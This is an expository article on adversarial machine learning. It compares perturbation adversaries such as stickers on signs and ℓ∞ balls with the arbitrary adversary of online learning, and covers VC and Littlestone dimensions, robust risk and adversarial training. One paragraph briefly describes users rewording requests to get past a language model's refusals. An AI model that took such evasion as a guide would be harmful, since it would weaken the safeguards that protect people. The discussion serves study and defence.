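# Adversarial examples and the arbitrary adversary of learning theory: which is stronger, and does one contain the other?

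## The question and the learning theory it needs

A machine learning program learns a rule from examples and applies it to new cases. Much of the theory about such programs assumes that the examples and the new cases come at random from the same source. An *adversary* is a real or imagined opponent who instead chooses some of the data to make the program err. Deep learning and learning theory have both studied adversaries for years, but they use the word for rather different opponents.

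In deep learning, the usual adversary is the *perturbation adversary*, which must start from a real input and may change it only slightly. Suppose a car's camera software has learned to recognise traffic signs from photographs. An attacker puts a few small stickers on a sign, and the software misreads it, though a human driver would not. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, gives this example alongside photographs altered with noise too faint to see.

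Learning theory's adversary, called the *arbitrary adversary*, has no such limit. Suppose a mail filter sorts messages one at a time and a user corrects it after each one. A spammer watches what gets through and can then write any message next, even one unlike anything sent before.

The arbitrary adversary can do everything the sticker adversary can and more, because a sign with stickers on it is one of the inputs it could show. But the two adversaries also play by different rules. The mail filter learns the right answer after every message and can correct its rule before the next. The sign reader gets no correction on the road, and the usual scoring counts a sign as lost if even one permitted arrangement of stickers would fool it. An adversary with fewer moves may therefore do more damage if its game is harsher on the learner. To find out whether this happens, we have to define both games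 exactly.

### Learning from a random sample

An *input*, written x, is the item to be classified, such as a photograph, a message or a number. Its *label*, written y, is the correct answer, which here is always 0 or 1. A *predictor* is any function from inputs to labels. The *hypothesis class*, written H, is a set of such functions. The learner competes with the functions in H or assumes that one of them gives the correct labels.

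The running example is the class H of all thresholds on the numbers between 0 and 1. A *threshold* is a function that labels a number 1 if it is at least some cut a, and 0 otherwise. Vaughan (2011), in *Introduction to the PAC Model*, suggests a person's height as the input and "tall" as the label. People disagree about where tall begins, and each opinion is one threshold.

The standard account of learning from random examples is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". An unknown function in H labels inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution D, which is also unknown to the learner. The learner receives m labelled examples and returns a predictor, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from D. "Approximately" means that the error need only be at most ε, since a finite sample can't be expected to bring it to exactly zero. The learner may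 also miss this target with probability up to δ, because the sample could be very unrepresentative, and this is why the name includes "probably". A class is PAC learnable if for every ε and δ some finite number of examples is enough, whatever D is and whichever function in H supplies the labels.

That last condition already allows for a weak adversary, who might choose both the distribution and the true function. But the adversary chooses only once, before the learner sees anything, and after that the inputs are random draws from that distribution.

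The description above also assumes that some function in H is correct on every example presented, which theorists call the *realizable* case. The *agnostic* case drops this assumption. If several people with different ideas of tallness supply the labels, no single threshold fits them all, so the learner's error rate has to come within ε of that of the best function in H instead of within ε of zero. If the best threshold errs on 8 per cent of inputs, an agnostic learner with ε = 0.05 may err on up to 13 per cent.

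Vaughan gives a full, short proof of how many random examples it takes to learn a threshold in the realizable case. Let c be the true cut. The learner puts its cut h halfway between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest example labelled 1, using an end of the interval if either is missing. It errs only on inputs between h and c, so its error is the probability of that gap under D.

Now we mark off a strip on each side of c, starting at c and running outwards until it holds probability exactly ε. (This assumes that no single number has positive probability. The result also holds without this assumption, but the proof takes a little more care.) If the sample contains a number in the left strip, that number has label 0, so h must lie to the right of it. If the sample contains a number in the right strip, h must lie to the left of it. So if the sample contains a number from each strip,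 h lies within the strips and its error is at most ε. If less than ε of the probability lies on one side of c, that side needs no strip, because a cut anywhere on it has error below ε.

What remains is the chance of missing a strip. One random input misses the left strip with probability 1 − ε, and m independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm) because 1 + x never exceeds e^x. The same holds on the right. The probability of missing at least one of the two is therefore at most 2e^(−εm), and this is no larger than δ as soon as

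m ≥ ln(2/δ)/ε.

For ε = δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is ln(40)/0.05, or about 73.8, so 74 examples suffice. This number is more sensitive to ε than to δ. Dividing δ by ten, to 0.005, raises it only to 120, whereas halving ε raises it to 148.

Neither D nor c appears in the formula, so the guarantee holds for any D and c, but the 5 per cent is an average over inputs drawn at random from D. The learner's cut is almost never exactly right, which leaves a gap between h and c that has low probability under D but contains infinitely many numbers. The 74 examples give no protection against someone who knows or guesses where the gap is and can choose the next input from it.

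Thresholds are learnable even though there are infinitely many of them, because learnability depends on how freely a class can label a small set of points. The *VC dimension* (Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) of H is the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. Thresholds can label any single number 0 or 1, by putting the cut to its right or to its left, but no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals, which label everything between two cuts 1 and the rest 0, have VC dimension 2, because they can label two numbers in every possible way but cannot label three numbers 1, 0, 1 from left to right.

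A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. It is easy to see why the dimension must be finite. Suppose H can label some set of 2m inputs in every way, D is uniform over that set, and the learner gets m examples. At least half of the inputs are then unseen, and every labelling of them agrees with some function in H that fits the examples, so the learner can only guess there. If the true labelling was picked at random, the learner will be wrong on half of the unseen inputs on average, which makes its expected error at least about a quarter. If the VC dimension is infinite, this happens for every m, so no sample is large enough. Proving that a finite VC dimension is enough is harder. The proof also gives sample sizes, which for fixed δ grow roughly as the dimension divided by ε in the realizable case and by ε² in the agnostic case.

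### What sets one adversary apart from another

Researchers who replace chance with an adversary must make several choices, and they combine these choices in different ways, so two papers on "adversarial" learning may have almost nothing in common.

One decision is what the adversary can choose. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes attacks at test time from attacks at training time. In a test-time attack, as with the traffic sign, the learner trains on clean examples and the adversary alters the inputs to the finished predictor. In a training-time attack, the adversary corrupts the training examples and the test is clean. When learning and prediction alternate, as with the mail filter, this distinction no longer holds, because each test message later becomes a training example. Some adversaries may also falsify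 labels, while *clean-label* adversaries choose inputs freely but the true function still supplies the labels. The true label of a perturbed input may itself be unclear. A stop sign with stickers is still a stop sign, but if someone takes a centimetre off the recorded height of a person who was only just tall, "tall" may no longer be the right label.

The two adversaries also differ in how freely they choose inputs. The perturbation adversary must choose from the *perturbation set* U(x), which contains every input that the clean input x may be changed into. For images, this is often the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small amount. The arbitrary adversary may choose any input. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) studies cases between random sampling and free choice, in which the adversary picks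 a distribution from a permitted collection and the input is drawn from it. This is random sampling if the collection contains only one distribution, and free choice if it contains, for every input, a distribution that always yields that input.

Adversaries also differ in when they move. The attacker with the stickers moves last, against a finished predictor that it can probe freely. The spammer moves in every round, after seeing all the earlier ones. An adversary may also delay part of its choice until the learner has predicted. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) defines a game in which the adversary first shows a perturbed input z, the learner predicts a label, and then the adversary chooses the clean input z came from and its label. The only constraint is that z must be a permitted perturbation of that clean input. The delay gives the adversary no extra advantage if it could work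 out the prediction in advance, as Ashkezari assumes. It can matter a great deal if the learner picks its label at random, because the adversary then sees the result before finishing its move.

The settings also differ in what information the learner has before and after it predicts. A deployed image classifier usually gets no feedback. In the standard online game, the learner gets the true label after each prediction, and in Ashkezari's game it also gets the clean input. In Goel and colleagues' game, the adversary inserts inputs into a random stream, and the learner always gets the true label but isn't told which inputs were inserted. The learner may or may not know U or the distribution of the clean inputs in advance.

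Finally, the settings score the learner differently. PAC learning uses the probability of error on one random input. Work on perturbations mostly uses *robust risk*, the probability that a random clean example has some allowed perturbation on which the predictor errs. Online learning counts mistakes over a whole sequence or, in the agnostic case, measures *regret*: the learner's mistakes minus those of the best single function in H on the same sequence. A learner that may abstain needs a different score. Goel and colleagues penalize each wrong prediction and each abstention on a random input, but not abstentions on inputs that the adversary inserted. These scores do not convert directly into one another. A robust risk of 5 per cent means that about one clean input in twenty has an allowed perturbation that causes an error, for as long as the predictor is in use, while a mistake bound of five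 means at most five mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

### Three senses of "stronger"

With so many decisions in play, "adversary A is stronger than adversary B" can mean at least three things.

"A is stronger than B" can mean that A has *more moves*, in that A may do everything B may do and something else besides. This compares what the rules allow each adversary to do, so we can settle it without mentioning any learner. This sense of "stronger" made the arbitrary adversary look like the obvious winner.

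It can mean that A is *harder to guard against*, in the sense that a defence against A is also a defence against B. To test this, one takes a learner with a proven guarantee against A and checks whether the guarantee also holds against B, perhaps after converting one score to the other.

Calling A stronger than B can also mean that A leaves *fewer classes learnable*. Every hypothesis class learnable against A is then also learnable against B, and at least one class is learnable only against B. The arbitrary adversary is stronger than chance in this sense, as Goel and colleagues show with thresholds. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, so random examples suffice to learn them, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite. The Littlestone dimension equals the number of mistakes an arbitrary adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when the labels are realizable, a result that *Private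 Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) credits to Littlestone (1988).

Why do people run the three together? Suppose that A and B play the same game, with the same timing, the same feedback, the same score and the same assumption about the labels, and that A simply has the longer list of moves. A learner's guarantee is a statement about the worst that can happen, and the worst over a long list is at least as bad as the worst over a part of it. So any guarantee against A holds against B, and any class learnable against A is learnable against B. More moves gives harder to guard against, and that gives at least as few learnable classes. (Perhaps exactly as few: the extra moves may be of no use to A.)

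The steps of this argument can't be reversed. A class may be learnable against both adversaries, but by two different learners, each of which would fail against the other's adversary. Comparing learnable classes then doesn't show which defence to use. The argument also requires the two games to match. The perturbation adversary of deep learning and the arbitrary adversary of online learning differ in timing, feedback and scoring, and often in how labels are treated, so showing that one adversary has more moves settles only the first of the three comparisons.

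## Adversarial examples as small changes to a test input

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a predictor that got the original right gets the altered version wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name in a study of image classifiers. The classifiers were neural networks, functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights to make the *loss*, a measure of how badly the network's output fits the right label, small on the training examples. Szegedy and colleagues kept the weights fixed and adjusted the image. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that made the network give it. For every image they tried, on every network, they found a change that was hard to see.

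Random noise does much less harm than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1, adversarial changes of about 0.065 per pixel made one network misread every training image. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel made the same network misread only 4.3 per cent of them. The adversarial images also fooled networks they weren't made for, including a network with smaller layers, which misread 20.3 per cent of them. Some even fooled networks trained on separate data, so an attacker may not need access to the network under attack.

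Adversarial examples also arise outside images and neural networks. Since at least 2004, researchers had studied spammers who disguise their wording. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted certain keywords in a file's internal structure. Removing a keyword could corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add keywords. A linear detector, tuned to raise a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of harmless files, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Attackers who couldn't look inside the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files. Against neural networks, the search for an attack at first stalled where the network's output was flat, which made the networks seem much safer than they were. The search resumed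 when Biggio and colleagues also steered it towards typical harmless files.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and gives label 1 if this score is above zero. Suppose the input is a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. (Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so this is eight levels up or down.)

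An attacker who wants a lower score lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. Each change moves the score by only 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 changes move it in the same direction, for a total of about 0.96. If the changes had random signs instead, most would cancel, and the typical total would be √3,072 ≈ 55 times a single contribution, or about 0.017. An image with a score of 0.5 would end up at −0.46 under attack and near 0.48 or 0.52 under random noise. The chance that random signs produce even half of the worst-case shift is at most e^(−3,072/8), which is less than one in 10^166, so even prolonged testing with random noise would make this classifier look safe.

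With n inputs, weights of average size m and a permitted change of ε per input, the worst case moves the score by εmn. Changes of the same size with random signs move it by about εm√n if the weights are of similar size. The ratio is √n, so an attacker's advantage over chance grows with the number of pixels, even if the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. The worst-case change in the score may not grow, because a classifier with more inputs might have smaller weights.

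Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a neural network, though not a weighted sum, behaves enough like one to be fooled by small changes to many pixels. They tested this with an attack that computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, this is exactly the worst change possible when no pixel may move by more than ε, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. For a neural network that classifies all ten digits, it only approximates the worst change, but the network still misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images. Training the network on images with random noise barely helped, as expected from the arithmetic. It still misclassified 86.2 or 90.4 per cent of the attacked images, depending on the kind of noise.

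*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but taken literally, the explanation is false of deep networks. Many deep networks are made up of linear pieces, and the explanation assumes a single piece around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that adversarial images lie across many pieces. This finding is compatible with the success of the one-step attack, because a function can bend many times and still rise steadily in one direction. Still, the linear explanation is better read as a proof that high dimension alone can be enough for adversarial examples than as a full description of what goes wrong in a deep network.

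### Robust risk and adversarial training

The attacks so far show that some changes fool some networks. Robust risk measures how often this happens for a given perturbation set, which for images is usually

U(x) = all images z with |z_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i,

where i runs over the input numbers. Geometrically this is a box centred on x, but researchers call it a ball, or more fully an ℓ∞ ball ("L-infinity"), because it contains everything within distance ε when distance means the largest change to any one number. An ℓ2 ball instead limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change.

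The *robust risk* of a predictor h is the probability that a random clean example (x, y) has some z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y, and *robust accuracy* is one minus this. The attacker moves last, so it can choose a different kind of change for each input. Because U(x) contains x, robust risk is never below the ordinary error rate, and enlarging the perturbation set cannot lower it.

It is also hard to measure. At 8/255 each of the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph can take up to 17 values, so U(x) can contain 17^3,072 images, or roughly 10^3,780. One bad image among these is enough to lose the example, and nobody can check them all. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the examples on which it fails. If the attack overlooks something, the count is too high, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the real thing. (For some networks one can prove that a particular ball contains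 no bad image, but the figures below all come from attacks.)

The most widely studied defence is *adversarial training*, which builds the attack into the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over z in U(x) of L(θ, z, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, looking for the permitted version of an image that gives the current network the highest loss. The trainer solves the minimization outside, choosing weights that keep the loss low even on that version. If the trainer could bring the maximum loss close to zero for every image, no permitted change to any image would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used.

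Neither problem has an exact solution for a real network, so training alternates between approximate solutions to both. The attack starts from a random point in the ball around a training image. It repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, moving back to the edge of the ball if the step leaves it. The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image with its original label, and goes on to the next images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already compared this kind of training to learning an adversarial game, and one can also read it as online learning in which the attacker supplies the inputs.

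The results of this training depend heavily on the attack used. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step attack and a large ε, the networks learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to the repeated one. The size of the network also matters. Small networks trained against the repeated attack assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the ordinary task. A large network did better on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of object. With ε = 8/255, it classified 87.3 per cent of clean test images correctly and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step attack. The same type of network with ordinary training classified 95.2 per cent of clean images correctly.

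Mądry and colleagues also tested whether their attack was missing much worse images in the ball. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that attacks that follow slopes won't find much worse images. They acknowledged that it can't rule out an isolated bad image that no slope leads to.

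### How robust image classifiers are now

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained networks with the best ordinary ones. The networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust network for each benchmark. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred kinds of object, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

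| Benchmark and permitted change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

After more than a decade of work, attacks that make changes people hardly notice still succeed on about a quarter of the test images in CIFAR-10, the easiest of the three collections. This is still a large improvement on 45.8 per cent, and the comparison probably understates it, because AutoAttack is a more demanding test than the attack used in 2017. The newest network on the list dates from 2024, so there may be better ones that nobody has submitted.

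Robust networks are also less accurate on unmodified images. The most robust CIFAR-100 network misclassifies about a quarter of them, compared with one in 25 for the best ordinary network. Some of the gap exists because the best ordinary networks have better designs. When Bunzel compared each robust CIFAR-10 network under the 8/255 limit with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap shrank from 12 to 7.6 percentage points.

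These percentages are all for one size of ball. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, for a smaller network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy falls from 46.95 per cent when the permitted change is 8/255 to 22.29 per cent at 16/255 and 11.48 per cent at 32/255. A predictor that always gave the same answer would get 10 per cent.

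Measured robust accuracies also depend on the attack. When researchers ran AutoAttack on published defences, nearly all had lower robust accuracy than originally reported. Most of the original testers had presumably acted in good faith, but it is easy to stop looking once one's own attack fails. AutoAttack is itself a fixed set of attacks, and an *adaptive* attack, designed for a particular defence, may find weaknesses that it misses. Even the figures in the table are therefore upper bounds on robust accuracy.

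### The small ball is a modelling choice

Mądry and colleagues restricted the attacker to a small ball to capture which images look alike to people, and they called better notions of visual similarity an important direction for research. The ball excludes some images that people would consider similar. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is invisible, but where a black edge meets a white background it changes some pixels by the full range from 0 to 1, which puts the shifted image far outside the ball. The traffic sign with stickers is also outside it, because the stickers change a few pixels a great deal. A ball large enough to include all these images would also include pictures of other things.

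The ball is also a poor model of many attackers. Few of them care whether each pixel stays within 8/255 of its value in some original image. Real attackers are limited by what they need to accomplish, so Biggio and colleagues called the choice of distance "application specific". Their PDF attacker needs a file that still opens and still carries its malicious code. Its perturbation set contains every file the attacker can make by adding up to a certain number of keywords. This set isn't symmetric, because the attacker can turn a short file into a longer one but not back. For spam filtering, they suggested limiting the number of words the spammer changes, so that the message keeps its meaning.

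Robust risk can handle these cases because its definition works for any family of sets U(x), even one that doesn't come from a ball or a distance. But it needs a clean input to start from, and some attackers, like the spammer who writes each message afresh, have none. Similarly, someone attacking an image classifier may take or generate any picture that people would agree shows a bicycle but that the classifier labels as something else. Researchers call such inputs *unrestricted adversarial examples*. They still have a true label, but they are not small changes to an existing input.

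The difficulty is greater with text. A language model is a program that answers or continues whatever text a user enters. Suppose its makers have trained it to refuse certain requests and a user wants to get round this. Counting changed words is a bad measure of how much a request has changed, since deleting the word "not" can reverse its meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. More importantly, the user has no reason to stay near any particular request, because any text that gets the forbidden answer will do. An experimenter can still define a perturbation set, such as every text that adds up to twenty symbols to a given request, and this may be convenient. But a model that refused every text in that set might still answer a paraphrase of the request.

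This attacker chooses inputs as freely as the arbitrary adversary does, but like the sticker attacker, it attacks a model that has already been trained. So not all real attackers fit one of the two games.

### Which label does a perturbed input have?

Robust risk as defined above counts h(z) as wrong if it differs from y, the label of the clean input. This is the *constant-in-the-ball* convention, and it treats every permitted change as one that leaves the right answer alone. Under the alternative, *exact-in-the-ball*, a perturbed input has whatever label the true function gives it. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, defined both. If c is the true function and x is a random clean input, the two risks are

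constant-in-the-ball: the probability that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x);

exact-in-the-ball: the probability that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z).

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, listed another option that is also common in the literature: comparing h(z) with the predictor's own earlier answer, h(x). This measures stability, not correctness, so a predictor that answers 0 to everything is perfectly stable even on inputs where 0 is wrong.

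If the true label never changes within U(x), then c(z) = c(x) and the two risks are equal. If h is also right on every clean input, comparing h(z) with h(x) gives the same risk. As Diochnos and colleagues noted, these assumptions are reasonable for invisible changes to a photograph. The conventions can give different risks when U(x) crosses the true boundary between the labels.

Under the constant convention, even the true function can have positive robust risk. Suppose people's heights, rescaled, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true cut for "tall" is 0.5, and an attacker can alter the recorded height by up to 0.03. A predictor with its cut at 0.5 is exactly right. But the attacker can move anyone between 0.47 and 0.53 across the cut, and the predictor's answer then counts as wrong, so its robust risk is 6 per cent.

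No other predictor does better. Each height x between 0.44 and 0.50 can be paired with x + 0.06. Only the larger height counts as tall, but the attacker can move both to their midpoint, x + 0.03, where any predictor has to give them the same label. The attacker can therefore make it misclassify at least one member of each pair. The pairs cover 12 per cent of the population, so any predictor misclassifies at least 6 per cent under attack.

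The true function has robust risk zero under the exact convention. A predictor that puts the cut at 0.5001 instead of 0.5 errs only on heights between those two values, so its ordinary error is 0.01 per cent. But the attacker can move any height between 0.47 and 0.5301 into that interval, so the predictor's exact-in-the-ball risk is 6.01 per cent.

| Predictor's cut | Ordinary error | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
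|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the truth) | 0 | 6% | 0 |
| 0.5001 | 0.01% | 6% | 6.01% |
| 0.52 | 2% | 6% | 8% |

These predictors are indistinguishable under the constant convention, but the exact convention sharply separates the truth from every other predictor, however close. A perturbation adversary under the exact convention can therefore exploit the small gap between the learned cut and the true one, much as an arbitrary adversary can, but only when a clean input falls near the gap. With evenly spread heights, this happens about 6 per cent of the time.

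The two conventions agree if nobody's height is within 0.03 of the cut. The balls around tall people then don't overlap the balls around everyone else, and the true function is right on every permitted perturbation, which is what "robustly realizable" means under the constant convention. Some classes almost never meet this condition. Gourdeau and colleagues gave the example of parity functions, which label a string of bits by whether the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits reverses the label, so if the attacker may flip a single bit, the true parity function has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100 per cent against itself.

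The constant convention can also understate a predictor's risk. Suppose that everyone's height is 0.49, so nobody is tall, and the predictor's cut is at 0.55. No permitted change gets anyone past 0.52, so the predictor always labels everyone "not tall" and its constant-in-the-ball risk is zero. But the true label of every height from 0.50 to 0.52 is "tall", so its exact-in-the-ball risk is 100 per cent. An altered input that changes the right answer but not the predictor's is an *invariance-based* adversarial example. The more familiar *sensitivity-based* kind changes the predictor's answer but not the right one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) is about the conflict between guarding against the two kinds. The conflict arises in the height example because any predictor that gives one answer throughout the ball around 0.49 must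 be wrong somewhere in it.

Image benchmarks can have the same problem when the ball is large. If an attacker may change each pixel by more than 0.5, it can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A predictor gives the grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10 per cent. Mądry and colleagues used this to challenge an earlier paper's report of 70 per cent accuracy for changes of up to 0.7. That figure came from testing only the one-step attack, which evidently failed to find the grey image. At 8/255 the problem is much less serious, because the original object normally stays obvious.

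Gourdeau and colleagues and Diochnos and colleagues both preferred the exact convention for theory because it counts only real mistakes. It is harder to use in practice, because scoring a perturbed image requires its true label, and nobody is available to supply that label during an automated search through thousands of candidates. The constant convention needs only the label already stored with the clean image. This may be why Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, still described the exact convention as much less studied.

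The choice of convention also affects whether the arbitrary adversary can do everything the perturbation adversary can. Under the exact convention it can, since a perturbed input with its true label is an ordinary labelled example. Under the constant convention, the perturbation adversary can take someone whose height is 0.51, record it as 0.49 and keep the label "tall", then show a person whose height really is 0.49 with the label "not tall". No function fits both examples, so an arbitrary adversary that must keep the labels realizable can't show both, even though it can choose any input.

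## The arbitrary adversary of online learning

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) described the online game that later work still uses. The learner can correct its rule as it goes, whereas a fixed predictor repeats its errors. The learner and the adversary both know the hypothesis class H, and each round has three steps.

1. The adversary shows an input, which may be any input at all.
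2. The learner predicts its label, 0 or 1.
3. The adversary reveals the true label, and the learner may change its rule before the next round.

In the realizable version, a single function in H must agree with all the revealed labels. The adversary doesn't have to choose that function at the start. It can declare one prediction after another wrong, as long as some function in H still fits all the labels it has revealed. Delaying the choice gives it no extra power over a deterministic learner, because it could have worked out the learner's predictions in advance.

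The learner's score is its total number of mistakes. A mistake bound limits that total but not when the mistakes happen. As Littlestone pointed out, the adversary can repeat one familiar input as often as it likes before showing a new one. A mail filter with a mistake bound of ten might be right for a year and then wrong about ten messages in a row.

### The Littlestone dimension

When the class H is finite, the learner can use a simple strategy called the *halving algorithm*. It keeps a list of all functions in H that agree with the labels so far, and predicts whatever most of them predict. Each mistake removes at least half the list. The true function always stays on the list, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of functions in H.

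The number of functions can be a very poor guide to the number of mistakes, though. Consider all functions that label exactly one input 1 and every other input 0. There may be infinitely many of them, but a learner that predicts 0 until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, because that mistake identifies the function.

The right measure comes from drawing the adversary's plan as a tree. Each branching point holds an input. From there, one branch leads to the input that comes next if the label is 0, and the other to the input that comes next if the label is 1. A *Littlestone tree* of depth d for H has d inputs on every path from top to bottom, and for every path some function in H gives exactly the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension, lit(H), is the depth of the deepest such tree, or infinity if there are trees of every depth. (Littlestone wrote of the "optimal mistake bound"; the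 newer name comes from Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*.)

An adversary with a tree of depth d can force d mistakes on any deterministic learner. It shows the learner the input at the top, declares the prediction wrong, follows the branch for the opposite label, and repeats with the input it finds there. After d rounds it reaches the bottom, and by the definition of the tree, some function in H agrees with every label it gave.

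If the dimension is d, the learner can also guarantee at most d mistakes. Let V be the set of functions that fit the labels so far. A new input x splits V into V₀, the functions that label x as 0, and V₁, those that label it as 1. At least one must have a smaller dimension than V. If both had the same dimension as V, we could put x at the root, above a deepest tree for each, and get a tree for V one level deeper than V's dimension allows.

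Littlestone's *Standard Optimal Algorithm* therefore predicts 0 if V₀ has the larger dimension and 1 if V₁ does. If the prediction is wrong, only the functions in the other set remain, and that set's dimension is at least one less than V's. The dimension starts at d and can't fall below 0, since the true function always remains, so there are at most d mistakes.

The halving algorithm compares the sizes of V₀ and V₁ instead, and this can lead it to make more mistakes. Littlestone gave a class of nine functions on eight inputs for which halving can make three mistakes, whereas the Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than two. But the Standard Optimal Algorithm has to compare Littlestone dimensions in every round, and these are hard to compute in general. It is therefore useful for proving what a learner could achieve, but nobody could run it for most classes.

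The VC dimension is never larger than lit(H). If H can label some set of k inputs in every possible way, we can build a Littlestone tree of depth k by putting the first input at the top, the second at both points of the next level, and so on. But lit(H) can be much larger than the VC dimension, because a Littlestone tree can have different inputs at the same level, so the adversary can choose its next input based on the last label.

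### Thresholds

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,023 and the possible cuts are 1 to 1,024, where the last cut labels every input 0. The adversary first shows 512, which half the cuts label 1 and half label 0. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary answers 0, which leaves the 512 cuts from 513 to 1,024, and it shows 768 next. Each round halves the number of cuts, so the adversary forces ten mistakes by the time one cut is left. Majority voting never makes more than log₂ 1,024 = 10 mistakes, so the Littlestone dimension is exactly ten. In general, c thresholds have Littlestone dimension log₂ c, rounded down, as Daga and Ramu (2026) prove from older results in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*

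If the threshold can be any real number between 0 and 1, there is always another number between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. The adversary presents that number and gives it the opposite label to the one the learner predicts. It can force a mistake in every round, however many they play, and some threshold will still fit all the labels. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite, even though the VC dimension is 1.

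This attack depends on unlimited precision. If heights run from one to two metres, the adversary's thirtieth question concerns a difference of about a nanometre. If the cut is a 16-bit number, there are at most 65,536 possible cuts, and the adversary can force at most 16 mistakes. Each further bit of precision allows at most one more mistake.

The adversary's power also depends on the learner not knowing which inputs come next. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) studies an adversary who must announce all its inputs before the first round. Thresholds can label n announced numbers in only n + 1 ways, so a learner that takes a majority vote over these labellings makes at most log₂(n + 1) mistakes. For 1,000 numbers, that means at most nine mistakes, compared with 1,000 when the adversary doesn't announce its inputs in advance. For any class of VC dimension v, the number of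 mistakes is at most of order v log n.

The learner depends on getting true labels. In *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (2025), the label it receives may instead be one that an earlier version of the learner would have given. On N possible inputs, an adversary can then force a number of mistakes proportional to N, or to the number of rounds if that is smaller, compared with only about log₂ N when the labels are true.

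*Finite Littlestone Dimension Implies Finite Information Complexity* (2022) notes that any class H of infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily many thresholds. This means there are lists of inputs and of functions in H, of any length, in which each function switches from 0 to 1 at a different place in the list of inputs. This is true even if H doesn't look like a set of cuts on a line.

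Many classes have small finite dimensions. Daga and Ramu computed the exact dimension for intervals on a finite number of points. On 1,023 points it is 18, a little less than the total for two separate binary searches. On seven points it is four, but the obvious method, which waits for an example labelled 1 and then searches for each end of the interval, can make five mistakes.

Some large classes also have good mistake bounds that a practical learner attains. Suppose a message is spam if it contains at least one of five words, and the filter doesn't know which five out of 10,000. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm learns such rules. Every word starts with weight 1, and the filter predicts spam when the weights of the words in the message add up to more than 5,000. After a false alarm, it sets the weights of the words in that message to zero. After a missed spam message, it doubles the weights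 of the words in it. If k of n words matter, Winnow makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes, which here is 134, whatever messages the spammer writes. This is not far from the best possible, since no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 50. The guarantee assumes that spam follows such a rule.

### What this means for neural networks

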